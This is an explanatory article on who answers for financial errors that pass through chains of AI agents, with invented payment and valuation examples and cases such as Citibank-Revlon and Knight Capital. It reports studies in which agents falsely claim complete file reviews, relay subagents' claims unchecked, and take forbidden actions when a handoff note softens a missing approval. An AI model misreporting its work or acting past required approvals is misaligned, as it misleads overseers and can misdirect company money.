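# Accountability for financial errors made by chains of AI agents inside a company

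## What is a handoff between AI agents in a company's finances?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading an invoice and entering it in the accounts. Some companies now use agents in purchasing, accounts payable (the team that pays suppliers), treasury (the team that manages the company's cash) and the teams that look for other companies to buy. When several agents share a job, each builds on the previous one's output. An error that leads to a wrong payment or an inflated valuation may therefore have passed through several agents, each run by a different department, and then past a manager who approved the result. Accountability for such errors is partly a technical question of whether anyone can find the step that went wrong, and partly an organisational and legal question of who must answer for it and who pays.

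There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from a Singapore government agency, instead lists common features: some independent planning and some power to act, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. It lists an agent's components as a language model, written instructions, a memory, the ability to plan, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. For finance the tools matter most, because with the right ones a model can change the ledger or send money, rather than just summarise an invoice for an accountant. IMDA published the framework in January and updated it on 20 May 2026, adding case studies on systems of several agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

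### The route of an invoice

For example, a supplier emails an ordinary invoice as a PDF. A first agent reads it and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the currency and the due date. A second agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, which the company used to order the goods at an agreed price, and with the record that the goods arrived. It also searches earlier invoices for a duplicate. Microsoft's sample scenario for customers, *Using AI Agents to build an agent to monitor invoices*, gives all of this work to agents. Someone with authority over the budget then approves the invoice. Treasury releases the payment to the bank, and the company's books show first a debt to the supplier and later its settlement. Agents can do parts of these last steps too.

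A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Anything passed on before the final payment or memo is an intermediate output. It can be a figure, a summary, a match result ("agrees with the purchase order") or a claim that an agent has done a check ("no duplicate found"). The next agent can compare a figure with the source PDF if it has the PDF, but it has much less to compare an unsupported claim about a check with.

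Software developers often use "handoff" more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, documentation for people who build agents, it means that a specialist agent takes control of a branch of the work. The alternative is a manager agent that calls specialists as tools and uses their results to write the final answer itself. Both arrangements are handoffs in the wider sense. The difference matters less for tracing an error than for designing the system, since a specialist's wrong figure ends up in another agent's input either way. When tracing an error, it matters more what information is passed on. A handoff can carry structured metadata or a filtered history of the conversation, so the receiving agent may get everything its predecessor saw, a selection, or only a few fields. A developer chooses which in advance, perhaps months before the agents receive a particular invoice.

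The orchestration layer is the software that decides which agent acts next and what it receives. IMDA describes three common patterns: agents that work one after another, agents directed by a supervising agent, and "swarms" whose members work at the same time and hand off to one another when needed. The software need not process an invoice in a fixed sequence, even if the steps look sequential on paper. Microsoft's *A Tour of the Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes a design in which the developer declares the agents and the permitted routes between them, and the agents choose among those routes as they work. Two invoices from the same supplier could then take different routes.

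The orchestration layer may also span several business systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, by Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), two consultants at the accounting firm PwC, describes an unnamed company where an agent in the sales software Salesforce closes a deal, which triggers an agent in Oracle, the accounting software, to book the revenue. The story is best read as an illustration. It shows that the orchestration layer needs its own name because each system has its own security team and access rules, and the coordination happens between the systems.

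Agents in one chain can have very different powers. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it has permission to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide when and how to do it. For example, an accounts-payable agent might reconcile invoices and flag discrepancies without any authority to release money (PYMNTS, *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance*). Accountants have long divided work between people in a similar way through separation of duties, which prevents any single party from both preparing and approving a sensitive transaction. Human involvement also varies. IMDA's scale runs from a person approving every step, to people approving only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, to the agent finishing the task and an auditor possibly reviewing it afterwards.

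### Finance agents in use in 2026

C3 AI, an American software company, uses its own invoice product in its accounts-payable team. Its product manager, Levi (2026), describes the process in *How C3 AI’s Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls*. (SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that requires public companies to be able to show how they handled their transactions.) An analyst forwards an invoice to the agent's inbox with a line of context. One agent matches each line of the invoice to a purchase order. Another compares the invoice with the supplier's history to catch bills that were sent twice or resubmitted with small changes. C3 AI split the work because a single agent did worse at both jobs. Conventional software handles steps that need no judgment, such as attaching the PDF. The system then posts a draft to Coupa, where the company keeps its official invoice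 records, and sends the analyst a link.

Ambiguous invoices go to a person, and in July 2026 most invoices still went through one. The company set its thresholds so that the system would skip an invoice rather than risk posting it incorrectly. Levi says that thousands of supplier invoices arrive every month, but not how many the agents have handled or how often they made mistakes. C3 AI also sells the product, so the article is good evidence that the arrangement exists but weak evidence of how well it works.

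OpenAI has spread agents across more of its finance organisation. In May, OpenAI (2026) listed treasury, tax, reporting, contract review and corporate development (the unit that handles acquisitions), and announced that it was building a procurement agent with PwC. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes in *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* that staff keep the sign-off. In the monthly close of the accounts, AI can draft an explanation of why spending differed from the budget and flag exceptions, but finance staff validate the numbers and are responsible for the result.

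Microsoft's *Field-Tested Resources*, a catalogue of tools from its own finance organisation, shows a similar range. It includes a sourcing agent that recommends suppliers, a credit-risk agent that emails a recommendation to the analysts who make the final decision, and a treasury agent that monitors world events and maps them to the company's financial exposures. All three of these companies sell AI, so their accounts call for some caution. BNY is a bank, and its *Annual Report 2025* mentions introducing "digital employees" for a variety of tasks. BNY had 134 of them in February, alongside about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026).

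None of these accounts follows a payment from a procurement agent to an accounts payable agent and then to a treasury agent. C3 AI's two matching agents work for the same team, and Microsoft's catalogue lists most of its agents as separate tools. The right departments already have agents, so the full chain is a modest extrapolation. Consultants already recommend something close to it. IBM's *How finance teams can operationalize agentic AI at scale* proposes a network of extraction, validation and orchestration agents that a company could reuse from purchase to payment, and adds: "No single agent 'owns' the process."

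"Own" can mean two things here. In OpenAI's developer documentation, the agent that owns a reply is the one that writes it. An accountable owner is the named person who must answer for an agent or a process, no matter who or what did the work. A chain that crosses departments may have no accountable owner as a whole, even if each of its agents has one.

### Four questions in one

The question of who is responsible for a bad payment can mean different things. Suppose no AI is involved, and a clerk mistypes a supplier's bank account number. A colleague who is supposed to check the number against the invoice doesn't, and the money goes to a stranger who spends it.

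| Question | Answer in the clerk's case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the error? | The clerk and the colleague |
| Who had a duty to stop it? | The colleague |
| Who must answer for it? | The head of accounts payable, as accountable owner of the process |
| Who bears the loss? | The company, unless it recovers the money or has insurance |

These questions are adapted from a taxonomy that *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. It distinguishes causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility. The first two types correspond to the first two questions. The other two match the remaining questions less closely. Having to answer for an error is closest to what the paper calls moral responsibility as accountability, but inside a company it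 usually depends on who holds which post, and the person who answers may have done nothing blameworthy. Bearing the loss is wider than legal liability, because a company that cannot recover its money has lost it whether or not a court would hold anyone liable.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since it requires only having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame or liable for it. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome and would not suffice without it. The wrong digit and the skipped comparison together misdirected the payment. If either had been absent, the payment would have gone through correctly or not at all, so both are causes. The test does not rank them, and Porter and colleagues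 chose it partly to avoid arguments about which cause matters most. In a chain of agents, the list of causes can get long, and it can include the agents themselves.

On Porter and colleagues' account, an agent cannot be the answer to the other three questions. It can be given the task of checking an invoice, but it can have no legal duty to do so, because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duty, because in their view it cannot choose to act otherwise. If a checking agent fails, the second question therefore applies to the people who gave it the task and those who had to make sure that it worked. Porter and colleagues also say that an assigned duty should, among other things, be clear, be achievable with the time and support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties.

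A party can bear a loss it did not cause. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a precondition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same taxonomy, allows for vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for an outcome it did not help cause. The textbook case is an employer that pays for an employee's mistake. The two positions are compatible if liability requires only that somebody caused the loss, not necessarily the party that pays.

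### The payment: kroner become euros

In an invented but ordinary case, a supplier bills a company 184,000 Danish kroner, or about €24,700. The procurement agent reads the invoice and passes "184,000" to the accounts-payable agent without the currency. The accounts-payable agent fills in euros. The treasury agent queues the payment for release, a manager approves it in a batch of 60, and €184,000 leaves the company's account.

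The supplier has now received €184,000, about €159,300 more than the company owed. Procurement, accounts payable and treasury each own one of the three agents. The manager is the only person who dealt with the payment between the invoice's arrival and the transfer.

### The memo: one month becomes a year

The second case, also invented, involves no payment at first. A company is considering an acquisition, and its agents prepare the memo that executives will use to decide what to offer. The business-development agent finds that the target had revenue of $2m in December. It multiplies this by twelve and passes on "revenue $24m".

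Analysts sometimes project a year from a single month and call the result an annualised figure or a run rate, but this figure has no such label. The target's revenue over the last twelve months was $15m, an average of $1.25m a month, so December was unusually good.

Another unit's valuation agent takes the $24m as the target's yearly revenue and multiplies it by five, so the memo values the target at $120m. The same multiple applied to the last twelve months' revenue would have given $75m. The memo therefore overstates the value by $45m, even though the agent's arithmetic is correct.

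## How do errors arise and grow at handoffs?

Both invented examples begin with a correct number. The supplier did bill 184,000, and twelve times $2m is $24m. The first handoff leaves out the currency in the payment example and, in the memo example, the fact that the figure is based on a single month. The next agent needs that information to interpret the number, but "184,000" and "revenue $24m" both look complete, so it has no particular reason to check the source.

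### Lost units and silent defaults

An agent may leave the currency out of a summary, or a developer may have designed the handoff with a field for the amount and none for the currency. The missing field removes the currency from every invoice, not just those an agent summarizes carelessly, and nobody will notice if the company tested the system only on invoices in euros.

A missing currency does no harm until something fills it in. Euros are a sensible guess in a company that receives most of its bills in euros. If four invoices in five are in euros, the guess is right four times out of five. However, a guessed currency looks exactly like one read from the invoice. The accounts-payable agent could have asked, but that would take time whenever the currency was missing, including the many times when the guess would have been right.

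*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) provides a widely used catalogue of such failures. It lists 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. Cemri et al. collected more than 1,600 logs of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and derived the categories from a close analysis of 150 logs. The human annotators mostly agreed on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

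The kroner payment fits several of the 14 categories. By the short definitions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), the procurement agent failed to share relevant information, the accounts-payable agent proceeded despite ambiguity, and nobody properly verified the output. A later taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels for one failure because causes can interact. A catalogue like this is useful for describing an error, but not for identifying a single culprit.

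The logs came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 doing coding, maths and general tasks, so the frequencies may not carry over to finance agents in 2026. Cemri et al. also concluded, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models alone would not remove all of these failures. This conclusion has held up fairly well so far, since much newer models still show several of the failures in tests.

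### Caveats that stop nothing

A caveat can survive a handoff and still lose its effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a document to an outside party before the security team has approved it. One model call reviewed the full record and correctly found that the approval was missing. A second wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action after seeing the note but not the full policy.

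When the handoff note passed on the blocking condition, the last agent never took a forbidden action. In another version, where the note left the missing approval for someone downstream to resolve, 76.7% of the notes no longer worked as a block, though they could still mention the approval as a formality. The last agent then took a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs.

These rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs go wrong, because the researchers chose what kind of note the model would write and told the acting agent to trust the note and treat caveats as non-binding. The results of the repairs are more useful to a company. In one comparison, adding an explicit stop label to the damaged notes cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite left it at 73.4%. In another, an instruction to check for visible authorisation cut the rate from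 85.2% to 1.6% but left the notes just as damaged. Anyone looking only at the outcome would have counted that as a success, but the next agent to use the same note would have had the same problem.

Even if the business-development agent had labelled its figure "revenue $24m (annualised from December)", the valuation agent might have copied the label into a footnote and still multiplied the figure by five. The valuation agent would find it harder to ignore an instruction not to value the company on this figure until someone has confirmed the last twelve months' revenue.

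### Claims of completion

Agents also tell one another what work they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such claims with logs of what the agents did. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not say it had missed any files.

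Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, opening every file in 47 of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed to have done so in another 39. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

These were reviews of code and documents, so the percentages don't apply directly to a search for duplicate invoices. But "no duplicate found" is the same kind of claim, and the agent that receives it may not check it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

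A true claim can also mislead. Suppose the purchase order for the Danish goods is also for 184,000 kroner, and the matching agent compares only the digits. It correctly finds a match and reports "agrees with the purchase order". To the treasury agent, this appears to confirm the figure of €184,000, although no one has compared the currencies.

### Early errors that become facts

After a handoff or two, the next agent treats a wrong figure like any other input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an error in the first agent's instructions. When the agents worked in a chain, the share that had adopted the error rose in steps as the work moved along. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which the later stages of a chain produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had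 any substance. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that an error may become visible only at the last step, although later steps can also correct it. This makes the responsible step harder to identify.

In the memo, the error also grows in dollar terms, because the multiple of five turns $9m of excess revenue into $45m of excess value. The percentage error stays the same, with both revenue and valuation 60% too high. The memo might also use the $24m to calculate a growth rate and a market share. An executive would then see three figures that seem to support one another, though all three are based on one good December.

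More capable models may catch some of the errors they inherit from other agents. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested agents that received out-of-date notes from another agent. More capable models relied less on the old notes, apparently because they compared them with current ones. When there were no current notes to compare, the old notes harmed every model. By contrast, the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models tend to agree with one another and rarely correct a shared mistake. Both could be right, since the first concerns outdated notes and the second concerns mistakes that several models share.

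A treasury agent that receives only "€184,000", without the PDF, has almost no chance of noticing that the original amount was in kroner, however capable the model. A chain that crosses departments may also mix strong and weak models. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), deliberately tampered documents caused errors mainly when a weaker agent read them and reported to a stronger one.

### Compounding and checks

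Agents that do different jobs don't back one another up. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that the whole is right only if every part is right, so small error rates add up.

Suppose a chain has five handoffs, and each keeps the currency 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep it is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so about 490 in 10,000 payments lose the currency before any check. To reduce that to 10 in 10,000, each handoff would have to keep the currency about 99.98% of the time. Not every loss leads to a wrong payment. If four in five of the affected invoices are in euros, defaulting to euros is correct for 392 of the 490, and the other 98 are paid in the wrong amount.

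Errors at different handoffs are correlated, because some invoices are harder to process than others. "Kr" can mean the Danish, Norwegian or Swedish currency, and an invoice that prints it only once, in a page header, could confuse every agent in the chain. If the same 1% of invoices caused errors at every handoff, 100 in 10,000 would lose their currency, compared with 490 if the errors were independent. Agents that run on the same model may also share weaknesses.

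That overlap lowers the number of errors but makes them harder to catch, because a checking agent may fail on the same invoices. The table uses invented rates to show how much the result depends on the check.

| Assumption about the chain of five handoffs | Payments with a lost or wrong currency, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no check | 490 |
| Same 1% of invoices fail at every handoff, no check | 100 |
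| Independent errors, check catches and corrects 90% | 49 |
| As above, but the check misses half of the errors entirely and catches 90% of the rest | 270 |
| Check corrects 90% of errors but spoils 1% of correct payments | 144 |

The last row has a real counterpart. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on spreadsheet tasks in which a separate verifier, Jev, could send an agent's work back for revision. The verifier raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.00% to 66.43%, but lowered that of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.86% to 81.07%. When more of the original work is right, a check has more chances to break something correct. In one of the stronger model's tasks, the verifier rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that were blank on purpose.

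A check that only holds a payment for review, without changing it, avoids most of this. Its false alarms cost staff time instead.

### Damage over long tasks

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up when nobody checks. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields and asked each to make reversible edits and then undo them. In the accounting test, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a fresh session. Another task converts the amounts to euros. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so any difference counts as damage.

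After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The average for all 19 models was about 50%. Giving four of the models basic tools, such as the ability to run code, made the results slightly worse.

Rounds in which a document's score fell by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the damage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such round in about 62% of its runs. A company that spot-checked a few ledgers could therefore easily see only good ones. The strongest models also tended to corrupt entries rather than delete them, and a wrong amount is probably harder to notice than a missing line.

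Compounding a short test's error rate over a long chain gives only a rough estimate of the final score. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits. If each later pair of edits had done the same proportional damage, it would have finished at about 56%, but it finished at 71.5%, perhaps because the fragile parts of a document break early.

The test is deliberately harsh. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls it a stress test and says that working systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. The models tested also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with late-2026 models. Scores rose quickly even among the models tested, from 14.7% to 71.5% between two OpenAI models released 16 months apart. The 25% figure is therefore probably too high for today's best models, by an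 unknown amount.

### Different arrangements of agents

Adding agents can also reduce errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent arrangements in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

The researchers found that "error amplification" was 17.2 times that of a single agent when agents worked separately and a final step pasted their answers together. It was 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the agents' work. These figures estimate, from the logs, how much extra work the coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The separate agents failed 63% of the time and a single agent 53%, so the separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the arrangements,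 the amplification figure did not by itself predict performance.

The type of task mattered more. On financial analysis at the level of a junior analyst, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a coordinated team 63.1%. The team could split the work, with one agent reading company filings while another followed the news. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On ordinary office tasks, teams and single agents did about equally well.

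An acquisition memo resembles the financial analysis because several agents can research the target separately. A payment is closer to the planning tasks because treasury cannot do its part until accounts payable has finished. The comparison is loose, since the planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft, but it suggests that splitting the work among agents is easier to justify for the memo than for the payment.

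Cross-checking between agents cut factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in the finance tasks, where agents could verify the numerical outputs. But more communication did not always reduce errors. Single agents made rounding and unit-conversion errors at a rate of 20.9% to 24.1%. A coordinator lowered the rate to 18.3%. Adding direct messages between the agents raised it to 26.4%, as rounding errors spread from one agent to another.

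### A shop with a manager agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a supervising agent in a tiny but real business. An agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, had run a shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. A third agent, Clothius, made and sold merchandise. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to go to a human before buying anything.

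With Cash as manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also doubled the number of store credits and tripled the number of refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, as a discount does. Measuring only discounts would therefore have made Cash look much more successful than it was.

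The shop began to make money, but Anthropic had also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and it suspects that the profits may have come despite Cash. Cash also missed things that Claudius missed. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes these shared oversights to the two agents running on the same underlying model.

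One of Cash's messages to Claudius contains a small error of the kind that handoffs spread. It lists a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should be $12,350.80. Claudius could have found the mistake by subtraction because it had all three figures, but an agent that received only the gap could not have.

Procedures helped more than the manager did. Claudius had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date when asked for a new product. Anthropic told it to look up prices and delivery times before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Clothius also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

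## Who was held responsible in earlier failures of automated finance?

Courts and regulators have little experience with AI agents that pass one another wrong figures, but they have dealt with expensive errors that passed through chains of people and ordinary software. In three cases with a detailed public record, who ended up paying had little to do with who had made the mistake. Citibank nearly lost half a billion dollars because its staff misread a software setting. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost almost as much in 45 minutes. In Britain, courts convicted about a thousand people who ran post offices, largely because of unreliable accounts.

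### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a $1.8bn loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 a few lenders were exchanging their part of this loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon owed them interest up to the day of the exchange. Revlon found it more convenient to pay every lender the interest accrued by then, totalling about $7.8m. The outstanding principal of about $894m was not due for another three years, and Revlon had no plan to repay it early.

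Citibank's payment software, Flexcube, had no straightforward way to remove departing lenders from Revlon's loan. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit's ruling on appeal, the easiest and perhaps the only way was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank, and rebuild the loan without those lenders.

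By default, Flexcube sent payments to outside parties. Judge Park (2022) explained in a separate opinion on the appeal, *In re Citibank*, that an employee had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, to suppress them. The employee ticked only PRINCIPAL, which was an understandable reading of the label, since the principal was what had to stay in the bank. Because the other two boxes were blank, Flexcube wired the $894m to the lenders.

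Citibank required three people to handle such a transaction. A maker entered the payment, a checker verified it and an approver reviewed their work. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. Jesse Furman, the trial judge, found that all three believed the PRINCIPAL box was enough. Because the checker and the approver shared the maker's misunderstanding, they did not catch the error.

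Furman found that Flexcube warned the user that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but did not give the amount. The interest payment was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning matched what everyone expected. A warning that included the amount would have been much harder to dismiss. The kroner payment has a similar gap, but there the missing detail is the currency.

Citibank sent each lender a statement that listed only the interest due, but wired more than 100 times that amount. A program that compared the statements with the wires before release would have caught the error without having to interpret Flexcube's boxes. Citibank didn't discover the mistake until the next day.

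The lawsuit was about who could keep the money. Nobody seriously disputed how the error had happened. The records showed which box and which three people were involved, and when it happened, and the Second Circuit noted that the great majority of the facts were undisputed.

Fund managers who controlled about half of the money soon agreed to return it. Ten others, who held just over $500m, refused. They had good financial reasons, since Revlon was in deep trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. All but one of the ten had already authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent. Their representative filed it at 2:06pm the day after the transfer, about twenty minutes before Citibank began sending recall notices.

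The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. New York recognises an exception called "discharge for value", under which a creditor may keep a mistaken payment that settles a debt, provided it did not know of the mistake. The state's highest court adopted the exception in 1991 in *Banque Worms*. A bank sent nearly $2m to a lender after the bank's client had cancelled the instruction. The client's loan was already due and the lender had no reason to suspect a mistake, so it kept the money.

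In February 2021 Furman applied the exception to Revlon's lenders. They had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had done nothing to cause the mistake, and in his view they had no reason to know about it. Four of the ten managers had looked into the payment and found that more than one of their clients had been repaid in full, which seemed more like a deliberate repayment than a mistake.

The Second Circuit overturned this decision in September 2022 for two reasons. First, the lenders had enough warning. Under New York law, someone who knows facts that would lead a prudent person to make inquiries is treated as knowing what those inquiries would have revealed. An insolvent company had apparently repaid a huge loan three years early and without notice, and the court thought a prudent investor would have asked why. Second, the loan was not yet due. Unlike the lender in *Banque Worms*,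 Revlon's lenders were not entitled to their money on the day it arrived. Park thought the second reason was enough and the detailed review of the warning signs was unnecessary.

Revlon's lenders had no reason to investigate, because learning the truth would not have saved them from any loss. The court therefore asked what a prudent person who did stand to lose something would have done. Similarly, a procurement department has little reason to recheck an amount if the resulting loss will appear in another department's budget.

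The supplier in the kroner example has a weaker case than the lenders had. It was not owed the extra €159,300 at any date, as its own invoice shows. If New York law applied, it would have to return the excess unless it had changed its position in reliance on the payment so much that repayment would be unjust.

By December 2022 all ten managers had agreed to return the remaining $504m, and Furman dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*. Citibank had gone without the money for more than two years and had paid for a trial and an appeal. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, so if Citibank had lost the appeal, it would probably have had to pursue a bankrupt company for the money.

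None of these rulings divided the blame among the three people, or between Citibank and Wipro. The courts did not need to, because the bank was seeking the return of its money, regardless of which employee or contractor had sent it. Regulators also dealt with the bank as a whole. Bloomberg News reported that Citigroup, the parent company, had to explain to them how the failure was possible. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, fined Citibank $400m for long-standing weaknesses in risk management and internal controls. It did not cite the Revlon payment, so the fine was not a penalty for that error, although the error illustrated those weaknesses.

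In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the employee who handled the payment and a second who checked it both missed the mistake. A third noticed it 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. No money left the bank. Citigroup reversed the entry some hours later and reported the incident to its regulators as a near miss.

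Two people overlooked a sum close to the yearly output of the world economy. But an error that large was fairly safe, because no bank could pay out $81 trillion. The third employee had time to find it only because the credit was still inside Citigroup. Paying €184,000 instead of €24,700 is a much harder mistake to notice, and the company's bank would easily make the payment.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

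Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460m. Orders at Knight passed through a chain made up mostly of programs. One part of the system received customers' orders, known as parent orders, and passed them to a router called SMARS, which split each one into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router needed a way to detect when a customer had all the shares, or it would go on buying.

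The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the failure back nine years to an old function called Power Peg in SMARS, Knight's automated order router.

| When | What happened | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers | Deleting the code |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete | Retesting Power Peg after the change |
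| Late July 2012 | A technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last | A second technician's review |
| 1 August, from 8:01 am | Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the emails as alerts |
| 1 August, after 9:30 am | The eighth server sent out child orders without stopping | A comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS, or an automatic halt |

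The new code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. Knight's developers had reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. The flag started the new code on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code, but they set off millions of child orders and about 4 million trades. When Knight stopped the system after 45 minutes, it held about $3.5bn of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15bn of shares it did not own.

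Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. The kroner example is similar, since the original PDF still shows the currency while the treasury agent queues the payment in euros.

Knight also had 97 emails that could have warned it in time. They arrived before the market opened and named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

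Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2m. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, gave delayed and inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

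The SEC brought its case against Knight and mentioned the technician who missed the eighth server only in passing, without giving a name. The case rested on a 2010 SEC rule that requires brokerage firms with direct access to the markets to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders. By the SEC's account, Knight had been in breach since at least July 2011, a year before the technician's mistake, so the firm would have been at fault even if the installation had gone perfectly.

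Knight had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, though other groups at the firm had one, and it did not require a second person to review the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event. It also faulted Knight for having no control immediately before orders left the firm. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch an error that SMARS introduced.

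Knight's compliance department had reviewed the controls in 2011 and decided that they satisfied the rule. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A company could easily repeat this with AI agents by confirming that each department's agent performs its own checks but never asking whether anyone checks the currency after the first handoff.

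Knight had already lost nearly $7.5m in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight had not considered whether other systems could also send out erroneous orders.

The rule does place a duty on one individual, the broker's chief executive, who must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed, but still counted the certificate as a violation by the firm. It brought no case against the chief executive personally in this order.

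In the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12m and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, and most of the cost fell on the firm and its shareholders. Knight's trades also moved the prices of dozens of shares, so some other investors who traded during those 45 minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

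### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

Citibank and Knight suffered the first loss when their own systems failed, so they had a strong reason to find the cause. The British Post Office, however, could pass its apparent losses on to someone else.

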